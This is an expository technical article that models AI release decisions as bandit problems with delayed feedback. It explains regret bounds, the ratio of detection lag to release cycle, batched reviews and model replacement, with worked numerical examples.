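# Sequential-decision models of AI deployment under delayed feedback

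## The decision to deploy AI when harms show up late

A sequential-decision model of AI deployment treats the release of an AI system as a choice that a developer or regulator makes repeatedly, each time using the evidence available so far. Much of the evidence about harm arrives late. Suppose a developer replaces its system with a new version every two months, starting in January, and a certain kind of harm takes six months to recognise because victims have to notice it and someone has to trace it back to the system. Evidence about the January version then arrives during July, after the developer has already released versions in March, May and July that may have the same fault.

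Bandit theory, a part of statistics and machine learning, studies repeated choices among options whose payoffs are unknown. It gives the most precise account of how much late evidence worsens decisions. Reinforcement learning, value-of-information analysis and optimal stopping cover cases that bandit theory handles badly or not at all.

### Releasing in steps and correcting afterwards

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing AI in steps, watching what happens in use, and correcting the problems that appear. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI document from early 2025, argues that if powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could prepare for it only by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If capability instead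 rises step by step, OpenAI argues, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", so deployment helps safety. OpenAI had earlier described a similar practice of learning at small scale before larger launches.

Some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real market deployment. Responding to calls for a pause on AI adoption, the economist Gans concludes in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* (Economic Policy, 2024) that slowing AI down does not make sense in such cases, though the argument weakens if nobody can reverse the rollout.

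Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the OpenAI statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is stronger when evidence arrives late. If harm takes six months to detect, a company that keeps models released until evidence of harm appears will keep each one released for at least six months, harmful or not. OpenAI also cautions in its statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The strategy therefore depends on lessons arriving in time and still applying when they do.

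### Rounds, options and regret

A *round* is the shortest period after which the decision-maker can change a deployment decision, which we take to be a month in the opening case. In each round the decision-maker picks one of K *options* (also called arms), such as hold, limited release, full release or withdraw. OpenAI chose something close to "hold" in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model and expanded testing before any release. Two months earlier, Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reported that the government had requested a limited release, with GPT-5.6 going out customer by customer. Internal use can also be an option, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes it as a stage between sandboxed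 research and external deployment.

Withdrawal is the option least certain to be available. A model that lists "withdraw" among the options assumes that somebody can choose it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the governance of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks and regulation. They found a named authority for expanding deployment but none for contracting it. Such an authority may exist inside companies without appearing in public documents.

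The choice is a *bandit problem* when the decision-maker learns only about the option it chose. (The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit: pulling one lever reveals nothing about the others.) A developer who makes a limited release does not find out what a full release would have done. *Regret* is the total payoff lost compared with a stated benchmark, usually the single option that would have done best in hindsight. Write $r_t(i)$ for the payoff of option $i$ in round $t$, meaning benefits less harms on one scale, $a_t$ for the option actually chosen, and $T$ for the number of rounds. Then

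$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) uses a slightly more general form of this definition of regret. The benchmark must use the same option in every round. If it can instead use the best option in each round, the measure is called *dynamic regret*, which becomes important once models replace one another.

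The *detection lag*, D, is the number of rounds between a decision and the arrival of evidence about its effects. The *release cycle*, C, is the number of rounds between one model and its replacement. The *lag ratio*, D/C, is roughly the number of further releases a developer commits to before learning about the effects of a given one. In the opening case, the ratio is 6/2 = 3. Monthly releases would double it and a four-month cycle would halve it, but evidence would not arrive any sooner in either case. *Outstanding feedback* is evidence about past decisions that has not yet arrived.

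| Formal object | Counterpart in deployment | Opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Round | Shortest time in which the decision can change | One month |
| Option | Hold, limited release, full release, withdraw | K = 4 |
| Payoff | Benefits less harms of one round's decision | Not fully known for six months |
| Feedback | Incident reports, audits, studies, lawsuits | Arrives after six months |
| Detection lag | Time from release to recognised harm | D = 6 |
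| Release cycle | Time from one model to the next | C = 2 |
| Lag ratio | Releases decided in the dark | D/C = 3 |
| Outstanding feedback | Months of use with unknown effects | Six, once under way |

Much shorter lags can raise the same problem. Carlucci and colleagues compare a thirty-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which a coding agent acts inside a company. If the agent takes one action a minute, the delay lasts thirty rounds, and thirty actions are awaiting feedback at any time.

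### Two options and a lag of two rounds

A small example with invented numbers shows where delay causes losses. Over six rounds, limited release has a payoff of 1 per round, which the developer knows from experience. Full release brings a benefit of 3 per round, but it may also do harm worth 4 per round, which would make its payoff −1. The developer can tell whether it does harm only after a lag of two rounds, so evidence about round 1 arrives at the end of round 3.

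A bold developer starts with full release and continues until evidence of harm arrives. If full release is harmful, the developer scores −1 in each of rounds 1 to 3, switches to limited release, and scores 1 in each of rounds 4 to 6, for a total of 0. Limited release throughout would have scored 6, so regret is 6. Without a lag, the developer would have switched after one bad round, for a total of 4 and a regret of 2. The lag therefore adds 4 to regret, because the developer spends two extra rounds in full release and scores 2 less in each than under limited release.

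A cautious developer tries full release for one round, then returns to limited release while waiting for feedback. If full release is harmful, the total is −1 + 5 = 4 and regret is only 2, the same as with no lag. If full release is harmless, the cautious developer gets 3, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, for a total of 14. Full release throughout would have yielded 18, so the cautious developer's regret is 4, while the bold developer's is 0.

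The lag therefore adds 4 to the developer's regret under either rule, in the harmful state for the bold rule and in the harmless state for the cautious one. If harm has probability p, the bold rule has an expected regret of 6p and the cautious rule 2p + 4(1 − p), which are equal at p = 1/2. The break-even probability is this high because the harm is only 4 a round. If it were 40, the cautious rule would do better at any probability above 5%.

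The example favors the cautious developer in one respect, because a single round of full release settles the question. If the harm were rare, one round would reveal very little, and the developer would have to run the risk for longer or accept knowing less. Algorithms can also take too much risk. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), a study of bandit algorithms that can fall back on a safe option, describes a failure in which delayed feedback makes the safe option look inferior, so the algorithm switches to aggressive exploration before enough evidence has arrived.

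### Stable odds and arbitrary sequences

Results about delay depend on the assumptions made about outcomes. In the *stochastic setting*, each option's outcomes come from a fixed but unknown distribution, like repeated throws of the same loaded die, so old evidence stays valid. A deployed transcription tool comes about as close to this setting as deployment allows if it gets drug names wrong at a steady rate, its model doesn't change, and its user base is stable.

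In the *adversarial setting*, outcomes may follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner. The setting does not require an actual adversary, only that the past may not resemble the future. It best fits fraud and cyberattacks, since the people behind them change their methods. It also fits a model that its developer keeps altering, or a tool that users keep finding new uses for. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret when outcomes are stochastic and multiplies it when they are adversarial.

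Most releases probably belong partly to each setting. The same chatbot can make ordinary mistakes at a stable rate while fraudsters search it for weaknesses. Even in the adversarial setting, the regret formula is poorly suited to attackers who respond to a release. It compares options against the outcomes that actually occurred, but these attackers would have behaved differently if the developer had held the model back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by modelling release as a game in which a laboratory's decision sets the capabilities of both attackers and defenders, and each side then responds.

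### Two meanings of delay

Suppose a medical chatbot gives bad dosage advice in March. The harm is complete that month, but the developer does not learn of it until hospitals' reports arrive in September. The bandit theorems describe this kind of delay, in which the payoff of round t depends on the decision in round t, but the developer observes it at t + D. If the developer withdraws the chatbot at the end of September, it does no further harm, although reports about earlier months keep arriving until the following March.

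Suppose firms adopt a coding assistant and stop hiring junior programmers, and some years later they lack people who can review the assistant's code. No monitoring could detect this harm in the first year, because it would not exist yet. It would develop later, as a result of the change in hiring that followed the decision to deploy. Withdrawing the assistant would not supply the missing reviewers.

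In the coding case, the payoff of a round depends on the whole history of decisions, so the natural tool is reinforcement learning, which tracks a *state* that decisions alter. The benchmark in the regret formula also becomes ambiguous, because the payoff of full release in year five depends on whether the firms spent the previous four years on limited release. Better detection can shorten the delay in the chatbot case, but in the coding case it can at most pick up early signs, such as a fall in junior hiring, and somebody then has to judge what those signs predict.

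Joulani and colleagues also assume that each piece of feedback is labeled with the decision it concerns. An incident report that arrives after three model changes may have no such label.

### What regret leaves out

Regret compares a decision-maker's results with those of the best option in the model. If the options don't include holding back a release or withdrawing it, a developer who always picks the least harmful release has zero regret, however much harm that release does. Low regret therefore means little without knowing which options the model included.

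Calculating regret also requires a single payoff, and people disagree about whose it should be. In the harmful version of full release, the benefit is 3 and the harm is 4. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit and bears a quarter of the harm. Full release then yields the developer 2 a round and limited release yields 1, so six rounds of full release produce no regret. For society, the payoffs are −1 and 1, and the same six rounds produce a regret of 12. Learning cannot close this gap, because the developer is already choosing the option with its higher payoff. Carlucci and colleagues face the same problem in their safety analysis. They define losses from the developer's standpoint and concede that this appears to understate the stakes. If a model is stolen, the company loses property, but everyone else may face uncontrolled proliferation.

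Regret adds up payoffs, so later gains can cancel earlier losses. That makes sense for missed advertising clicks. Liaw (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observes that nearly all sequential-decision theory assumes every error is recoverable, for instance by limiting how bad a reward can be. If a single action can do irreparable damage, an algorithm that learns by trying every action may cause that damage.

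### Where the theorems come from

The economic models of learning and adoption by Gans and others address AI directly. The bandit theorems were written for advertising, recommendation and trials, and have to be reinterpreted to apply to AI deployment. Joulani and colleagues start from web advertising, where an engine must keep serving ads to other users while it waits to see whether the first one clicks. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives healthcare, finance and recommendation systems as the usual settings. By contrast, Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that chooses between deploying AI now, running a limited pilot and waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) concerns technologies, such as AI, that people learn about both by using them and by letting time pass.

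Nobody appears to have published a full translation of theorems on delayed feedback into decisions about releasing AI. The closest work is *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which proposes a system that infers the risk of a deployed AI from its behaviour and adjusts its data, hardware and models in response. The paper proves a regret bound for the adjustment, but the bound has no term for late feedback. An earlier form of the idea behind the lag ratio appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which discusses "control lag", where a system changes again before people have assessed the last change and responded to it. The discussion is conceptual and does not calculate the loss the lag causes.

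An experiment in *Prudent-Banker* runs for 50,000 rounds with 100 options, whereas a developer who decides monthly among four options makes sixty decisions in five years. If harms take six months to detect, the developer makes the first six decisions after the initial release without any evidence. Guarantees about long-run average regret are therefore less useful to such a developer than a good estimate of how much harm those early decisions can do.

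## How regret grows with delay when the options stay the same

The simplest case to analyse is a choice between options that never change. Suppose the developer of a transcription tool for hospitals chooses between two configurations each round and learns D rounds later how well that round went. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a single round's choice can change the total payoff by at most 1. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret in the stochastic setting but multiplies it in the adversarial one, because feedback stays useful for different lengths of time in the two settings.

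Some regret is unavoidable even with instant reports. An average of m noisy results is typically off by about 1/√m. A learner (the bandit literature's word for whoever or whatever makes the choices) that spreads T rounds evenly over K options gets T/K results for each, so it cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than √(K/T). Choosing an option that is worse by that amount in all T rounds gives a regret of T × √(K/T) = √(KT). Up to constants, this is the best worst-case guarantee without delay in both settings.

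### Stable odds: paying for the lag once

Suppose the tool's error rates are stable, and 40 results are enough to show that setting B is worse than setting A. With instant reports, a learner uses B 40 times and drops it. With a lag of 100 rounds, a learner that stays with B until the fortieth result arrives uses it 140 times. The extra 100 uses add regret equal to 100 times the gap between the settings. After that, the lag adds no more regret, because the error rates haven't changed and late reports are as useful as fresh ones. In the six-round example of the previous section, a lag of two rounds added 4 to the bold developer's regret, and it would have added the same 4 over sixty rounds.

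Joulani and colleagues turn this into a theorem by means of queues. They take any learner built for instant reports and keep a queue of unused results for each option. When the learner asks to try B and B's queue holds a result, the learner gets that result at once and no real round passes. When the queue is empty, the system keeps choosing B in the real world until a report on B comes in. Each option's results are independent draws from one distribution, so their order makes no difference, and the inner learner behaves as if there were no delay. The system as a whole chooses B more often than the inner learner does, but the excess is never larger than the greatest number of reports on B that were outstanding at one time. Hence

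$$R_T \;\le\; R_T^{\text{no delay}} + \sum_i \Delta_i\, G_i ,$$

where $R_T$ is expected regret, $\Delta_i$ is the gap in average payoff between option $i$ and the best option, and $G_i$ is the expected maximum of outstanding reports on option $i$. With a fixed lag, $G_i$ is at most D. The horizon T does not appear in the delay term.

Delay adds some regret under any method. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, point out that no report arrives during the first D rounds, so any learner has to guess and can expect to lose the average gap in each of them. With two settings that differ by 0.1 and a lag of 100 rounds, guessing adds about 5 to the regret. The algorithm in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum.

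Many learners do worse, because the sum in the formula can count the delay once for every option. Lancewicki and colleagues showed that regret can be this large under one popular rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks whichever option looks most promising when uncertainty counts in its favour. Under delay, UCB may pick the same option for D rounds before a disappointing result arrives, then do the same with the next option. Successive elimination instead rotates through all the options still in contention and drops one when the results show it to be worse. Collecting m results on each of K options can take UCB K(m + D) rounds, but elimination needs only about Km + D, because it waits for results on all the options at the same time. If a developer tries one of four options each month, waits six months for each result and needs three results per option, UCB could take 36 months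 and elimination about 18.

In the same researchers' simulations with 20 options, UCB did better with no delay, but elimination overtook it when the delay reached around 200 rounds. The drawback of rotation in deployment is that the developer has to keep a suspect option in use, at least for some users, until the evidence rules it out.

### Arbitrary sequences: D + 1 learners taking turns

The queues fail in the adversarial setting because January's results may not predict August's. For that setting, Joulani and colleagues instead extend a construction that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. Their version runs D + 1 separate learners that take turns. With monthly rounds and a six-month lag, there are seven learners. The first decides in January and again in August, by which time the report on January has arrived. The second decides in February and September, and so on. Each learner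 therefore has the report on its last decision before it decides again.

Let f(T) be the regret that one such learner guarantees over T rounds without delay. Each of the D + 1 learners makes T/(D + 1) decisions, so its regret is at most f(T/(D + 1)), measured against the option that was best for its own months. One option used in every month cannot do better than seven options, each chosen to suit one learner's months. The regret of the whole arrangement is therefore at most the sum of the seven:

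$$R_T \;\le\; (D+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{T}{D+1}\right).$$

If f(T) = √T, leaving out constants and the number of options, then

$$(D+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{D+1}} \;=\; \sqrt{(D+1)\,T}\,,$$

which is √(D + 1) times the regret without delay. The penalty comes from the square root. If regret rose in proportion to the number of decisions, splitting the work would cost nothing. Under a square root, regret per decision falls as a learner gains experience, and splitting leaves every learner with little of it. Over five years, each of the seven makes only eight or nine decisions. As a way of running a company this would be absurd: seven committees, none of them allowed to read the others' files.

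Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they had no lower bounds for the bandit case, so it was reasonable to suspect that the multiplicative penalty was a weakness of the construction. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) showed that it was. It uses a single learner that updates whenever a report arrives and chooses at random, with probabilities that change slowly. An option's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/D per round, and so by a factor of less than 2.72 over a delay of D rounds. A choice based on evidence D rounds old is therefore close to the one the learner would make with current evidence. Regret is about √((K + D)T), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √((D + 1)KT) for splitting. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that no learner can do better, up to logarithmic factors.

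*An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) gives a simple argument for the lower bound. An adversary divides the rounds into blocks of length D, holding payoffs fixed within each block and changing them between blocks. No report from a block arrives before the block is over. In effect the learner makes T/D decisions, each with D times the usual stakes, so its regret is about D × √(T/D) = √(DT). The learner has no feedback on the current payoffs during any block, whereas with stable odds it would lack feedback only at the start.

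"Adds" and "multiplies" are slightly misleading labels for the later bounds. The adversarial penalty can also be written as an addition, because √((K + D)T) is never more than √(KT) + √(DT), and *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* writes it that way. The difference between the settings is that only the adversarial penalty keeps growing with T.

### Ten thousand rounds with a lag of one hundred

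If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret without delay is about √20,000 ≈ 141 for K = 2 options and T = 10,000 rounds. A delay of D = 100 rounds adds at most 100 to this in the stochastic setting, but raises it to about √(102 × 10,000) ≈ 1,010 in the adversarial setting.

| Setting | No lag | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, √(KT) + D | 141 | 241 | 341 |
| Adversarial, √((K + D)T) | 141 | 1,010 | 1,421 |
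| Adversarial with separate learners, √((D + 1)KT) | 141 | 1,421 | 2,005 |

Doubling the lag adds another 100 to the regret in the stochastic case and raises it by about 41% in the adversarial case. A longer horizon widens the difference. Over a million rounds with D = 100, regret is 1,414 with no lag, 1,514 in the stochastic case and 10,100 in the adversarial case. Compared with no lag, regret is 7% higher in the stochastic case and about seven times as high in the adversarial case.

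These figures show how regret scales but are poor estimates of its size. The stochastic penalty is 100 only if every blind round loses a full unit; with a gap of 0.1 between the settings, the unavoidable part was about 5. The adversarial figure, by contrast, is too low. Zimmert and Seldin's bound, which includes the constants, is 4√(KT) + √(8 × total delay × ln K), or about 2,900 for K = 2 and D = 100.

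A developer will rarely know which row of the table applies. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* offers a single algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of the optimum in either setting. It starts as successive elimination and switches to an adversarial algorithm if the results stop looking like draws from fixed distributions. It has to keep trying rejected options occasionally to detect whether one has improved. Those trials do little harm when the options are advertisements, but they may be unacceptable when the rejected option is a release that has already hurt people.

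### Outstanding reports and shared features

So far every report has taken exactly D rounds. In practice delays vary, with some harms coming to light within a week and others after years, but the longest delay usually doesn't determine how much regret grows. Joulani and colleagues' scheme of separate learners creates a new learner only if all the existing ones are still waiting for reports, so it needs one more learner than the largest number of reports outstanding at one time. If a single report takes 9,000 rounds and every other takes ten, at most eleven are ever outstanding and twelve learners are enough. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) observe in *Delayed Bandits* that the maximum number outstanding is never larger than the longest delay, and that a few very long delays barely affect it. A decision-maker can also count outstanding reports at any moment without knowing when they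 will arrive. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm uses this count to set how strongly it reacts to new evidence.

Their adversarial bound depends on the square root of total delay, which a few extreme cases can inflate. Suppose 100 reports out of 10,000 are 9,000 rounds late and the rest are instant. Total delay is 900,000, and its square root is 949. But a round can lose at most 1, so counting those 100 rounds as total losses and leaving out their delays gives a penalty of 100. Zimmert and Seldin call this "skipping", and their refined algorithm does it without knowing in advance which reports will be late.

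Deployment options also tend to share features. For example, a limited release and a full release may both have access to outside tools, so a result for one is partly evidence about the other. A *linear bandit* describes each option by n features and takes its expected loss to be a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. This speeds up learning when there are many options and few features. It could also have increased the regret caused by delay, since a single missing report makes the estimates for every option less precise. The best earlier bound had a delay penalty of n^(3/2) times the mean delay, or about 1,118 for five features and a mean delay of 100 rounds.

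Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, proved that this factor is unnecessary when delay does not depend on the loss. The penalty is then proportional to the mean delay of the slowest option, here 100, regardless of the number of features. If an adversary sets the delays, the maximum number of outstanding reports replaces the mean delay, and the penalty gains an extra logarithmic factor.

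Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it tries a calculated mix of options until enough reports arrive, estimates the weights, drops the options that are clearly worse, and halves the error it will tolerate in the next phase. A mix that is efficient with instant reports may include some options very rarely, and waiting for reports on them would prolong the phase. The algorithm therefore rebalances the mix so that every option in it gets a minimum share.

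The weighted sum is restrictive because it adds up each feature's effect separately. Tool access and a weak content filter, for example, might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Adding a separate feature for the combination lets the model represent this, but it increases n and slows learning.

The most useful form of the result concerns quantiles:

$$R_T \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{nT/q} \;+\; W_q .$$

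The sign ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, q is a share of the reports, and W_q is the number of rounds within which that share arrives even for the slowest option. The bound holds for the most favourable q, which the learner doesn't need to know. With a lower q, the learner waits less but learns from fewer reports.

Suppose there are two unrelated options (n = 2), and that over 10,000 rounds 90% of reports take 20 rounds while the other 10% take 5,000. The mean delay is 518 rounds, and roughly that many reports are outstanding once the process is well under way. With q = 0.9 the bound is about √(20,000/0.9) + 20 ≈ 169, again without constants and logarithms, so the late tenth of the reports adds very little to the bound. Lancewicki and colleagues earlier proved a bound of this type for unrelated options. Their bound holds even when some reports never arrive. If half of them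 never arrive and the rest are instant, the square-root term rises from 141 to 200.

Late reports can be tolerated in this way only if the delay is unrelated to the result. If the worst harms are the slowest to surface, the 90% of reports that arrive promptly are a misleading sample.

### How few decisions are enough

Late evidence is one obstacle to a quick reaction, and the calendar is another. Safety reviews, audits and board meetings come at intervals. In a *batched bandit* the learner can change course only at M points, counting the initial choice, and the results of each batch become available together at its end. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that regret in the stochastic setting is then about

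$$\sqrt{K}\; T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For K = 2 and T = 10,000 the formula gives these values:

| Decisions, including the first | Regret, constants dropped |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 3 | 273 |
| 4 | 192 |
| 5 | 164 |
| One every round | 141 |

Over 10,000 rounds, making five decisions works nearly as well as making 10,000. The number of decisions needed grows like log log T, where T is the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million requires only about one more decision.

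The timing of the decisions matters a great deal. With three decisions, Gao and colleagues' schedule has the learner try both options for about 193 rounds and then review the results. The learner tries any options still in contention until about round 2,683, reviews again, and commits to one option for the remaining 7,317 rounds. Early batches are short because the learner starts with no information, and the last can be very long because a serious mistake is unlikely by then. Gao and colleagues also found that choosing each review date based on the results so far is essentially no better than fixing the best schedule in advance. A regulator can therefore announce review dates before a release.

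If the gaps between options are large, a learner without batches can do much better than the worst-case √(KT), but a batched learner needs more reviews to keep that advantage. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret with M batches is about T^(1/M) times the best possible. For ten batches over 10,000 rounds, this factor is 2.5. According to *Batched bandit problems* (2015), a limit on the number of batches matters only when it is far below the logarithm of T (about 9 here), and limits in clinical practice are often that low.

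Batched learners also need good records. Most of this work assumes that the learner can keep unlimited information between updates, as *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) points out. A developer that deletes its logs, or cannot tell which setting was running when an incident occurred, does not meet this assumption.

Learners often cannot choose when they update. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies the case where update dates are imposed from outside. In the stochastic setting, the paper measures difficulty by the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of rounds before it. If no batch is much longer than the history before it, regret is the same as without batches, up to logarithmic factors. In the adversarial setting, regret depends on the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths, so even one long batch can make regret large.

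The three-decision schedule can perform much worse against an adversary than in a stable setting. An adversary can make both options equal for the first 2,683 rounds and then pick one at random to be worse by 1 in every later round. The learner has no basis for its last choice, so it is wrong half the time and its expected regret is about 3,659. A hundred equal batches of 100 rounds would guarantee an expected regret of at most about 1,414. Early scrutiny followed by a long period without review is therefore close to optimal for a tool whose faults are stable, but very risky for one that fraudsters are learning to exploit.

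### Does the average loss vanish?

All these regrets, apart from those with very long batches in the adversarial setting, grow more slowly than T, so regret per round tends to zero even when feedback is delayed. The theorems therefore support the conclusion that a developer who keeps releasing and learning will end up doing about as well as if it had known the best option all along, but only under three conditions that AI deployment may not meet.

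Average regret becomes small only if the horizon is long compared with the lag. With two options and no delay, it takes 20,000 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.01 a round. A lag of 100 rounds raises that to about 37,000 if outcomes are stochastic and just over a million if they are adversarial. If each round lasted a month, even the 10,000 rounds in the worked example would take more than 800 years.

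A developer who chooses among four options every month for five years, and receives feedback six months late, has K = 4, D = 6 and T = 60. Without constants, regret is about 21 in the stochastic setting and 24 in the adversarial one, out of a maximum of 60. Both figures are large, and the difference between the settings has almost disappeared at this scale. With constants, Zimmert and Seldin's bound is about 125, which guarantees nothing because regret over 60 rounds cannot exceed 60. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 261 months, or nearly 22 years, though the developer may do far better in practice than the bound guarantees.

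A month of use by thousands of people gives the developer much more than one noisy result. This helps a good deal when the odds are stable, but not against an adversary who changes the payoffs before the reports arrive, because the extra data is only about the earlier payoffs.

The theorems also require losses to be bounded. They place every payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, or limit the gaps between options in some similar way, and the scale must include the worst possible outcome of a round. Suppose the worst possible round is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary bad one. An adversarial regret of 1,010 on the theorem's scale then equals the loss from 1,010,000 ordinary bad rounds, or an average of 101 per round over 10,000 rounds. The average still tends to zero as T grows, but at 10,000 rounds it is unacceptably high. These models also exclude losses that permanently change what later rounds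 are worth.

Finally, the options must stay available long enough for the learner to use what it has learned. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, studied a platform where new items arrive every round and expire soon, like the content cards that the phone lock-screen service Glance shows for at most 48 hours. The learner in their model sees results immediately, but every policy's average loss still stays above some positive level however long the platform runs, because there are always new items to learn about. That level falls only if the platform makes more displays per round and so learns about each item faster. With 10,000 displays and at least 100 new items per round, it is on the order of 0.01, ignoring constant factors. A developer that replaces its model every few months has the same problem, and it also gets its reports late.

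## What changes when models are replaced before their harms are known

When the options never change and outcomes are stochastic, a lag adds to regret only once, at the start. A developer that keeps replacing its model may incur that added regret with each replacement. Suppose the hospital transcription tool gets a new speech model every 1,000 rounds, and the configuration that suited the old model may not suit the new one. With a lag of 100 rounds, the developer has no reports on each new model for its first 100 rounds. The reports that arrive during those rounds are about the previous model.

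Since no single configuration may suit every model, dynamic regret is a better measure here than regret against the best fixed option.

### Paying for the lag after every change

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, proved a lower bound on dynamic regret for this situation. Write Γ for the number of times the environment changes in T rounds, which leaves Γ + 1 stable stretches. For any learner that sees only the late outcomes, there is an environment in which regret is at least of the order of

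$$\min\left\{T,\; \sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T} + (\Gamma+1)D\right\}.$$

The argument assumes that the learner is told of each change as it happens, so it can discard its old evidence and start again. It would not have this advantage in practice. Within a stable stretch of l rounds, the learner faces an ordinary stochastic problem. Noise adds about √(Kl) to its regret, and the blind rounds at the beginning add about D. If the stretches are equally long, l is T/(Γ + 1). Over all the stretches, the noise terms sum to √(K(Γ + 1)T) and the blind-round terms to (Γ + 1)D. A learner that must detect the changes itself cannot do better. The bound is capped at T because each round adds at most 1 to the regret.

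To apply this to deployment, let each change be the arrival of a new model, one every C rounds, so that Γ + 1 = T/C. Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per round:

$$\min\left\{1,\; \sqrt{K/C} + D/C\right\}.$$

The part due to delay is the lag ratio. This restates the theorem, but makes it easier to see that this part does not depend on T. With fixed options, average regret shrank towards zero as the rounds went by, whereas here a developer can go on for decades without its average loss falling. The lag ratio is the share of a model's life in which the developer has no evidence about it, and also the share of reports on that model that arrive after its retirement.

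When the feedback lag equals the replacement cycle, both shares reach 100%, because the first report on a model arrives just as its successor takes over. Vernade and colleagues give this as their extreme case, in which all feedback is obsolete when it arrives and no learning is possible. A longer lag makes no difference by this measure, because both shares are already at their maximum.

### Ten models in 10,000 rounds

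In an example with two options and 10,000 rounds, ten models follow one another in cycles of 1,000 rounds. The noise term is √(2 × 10 × 10,000) ≈ 447. A lag of 100 rounds adds 10 × 100 = 1,000, which brings the bound to about 1,450. A lag of 500 brings it to about 5,450, and at a lag of 1,000 it reaches the maximum of 10,000. The table shows other cycles for comparison.

| Lag D | Cycle C | Lag ratio | Noise term | Delay term | Bound |
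|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 (no replacement) | 0.01 | 141 | 100 | 241 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 447 | 1,000 | 1,447 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 447 | 5,000 | 5,447 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 447 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1,414 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A lag of 100 rounds is almost harmless if the developer never replaces the model, but ruinous if the developer replaces it every 100 rounds. Whether six months is a long time to wait for evidence of harm therefore depends on how long the model will be in use.

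As with fixed options, the proportions in the table are more reliable than the totals. The bound also describes a difficult environment, and a real one may be easier. Vernade and colleagues think that existing methods that detect changes and restart would match the bound up to logarithmic factors, but they do not prove it.

If a new version is released every two months and feedback takes six months to arrive, the ratio of lag to release interval is 3, far past the point where the loss levels off. Thousands of users per version could make the noise term negligible, but the results for a version released in January would still not arrive until July.

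The levelling-off is less abrupt if release dates are irregular. If each model has a constant chance of replacement in every round and an average life of C rounds, the chance that it is still in use when a report on it arrives after a delay of D rounds is about $e^{-D/C}$. That is 90% when D/C is 0.1, 37% when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3. Some evidence therefore still arrives in time when D/C is 1, but only because some models last longer than average.

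Delay is harder to handle when outcomes follow no fixed distribution. *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversarial setting in which the decision is a quantity, such as the share of users who get a new release. The learner finds out late which way it should have adjusted its decision, and by then the best decision may have changed. The paper proves that regret over T rounds is about √(dT(P + 1)), where d is the average delay and P is the total change in the benchmark's decision from round to round. A lower bound of the same form, with the longest delay in place of the average, shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

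This formula multiplies delay by change under a square root. With P + 1 set to 10 for the ten models, a delay of 100 rounds gives a total loss of about 3,160, more than twice the figure in the table. Dividing by T gives the average loss, √(D/C), which is the square root of the lag ratio. At a ratio of 0.1 the average loss is 0.32 a round, and halving the lag reduces it by only 29%. The two formulas agree at a ratio of 1, where both reach the maximum. A developer who learns only how well its own choice went, and not which way to adjust it, has an even weaker guarantee.

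### Lessons that outlive the model

The bound of Vernade and colleagues assumes that the learner gets no early signals. They show that with good early signals, the delay adds to the learner's regret only once. The bound also assumes that the learner can't use what it learns about one model to judge the next, because the payoffs in each stretch may be unrelated to those in earlier stretches.

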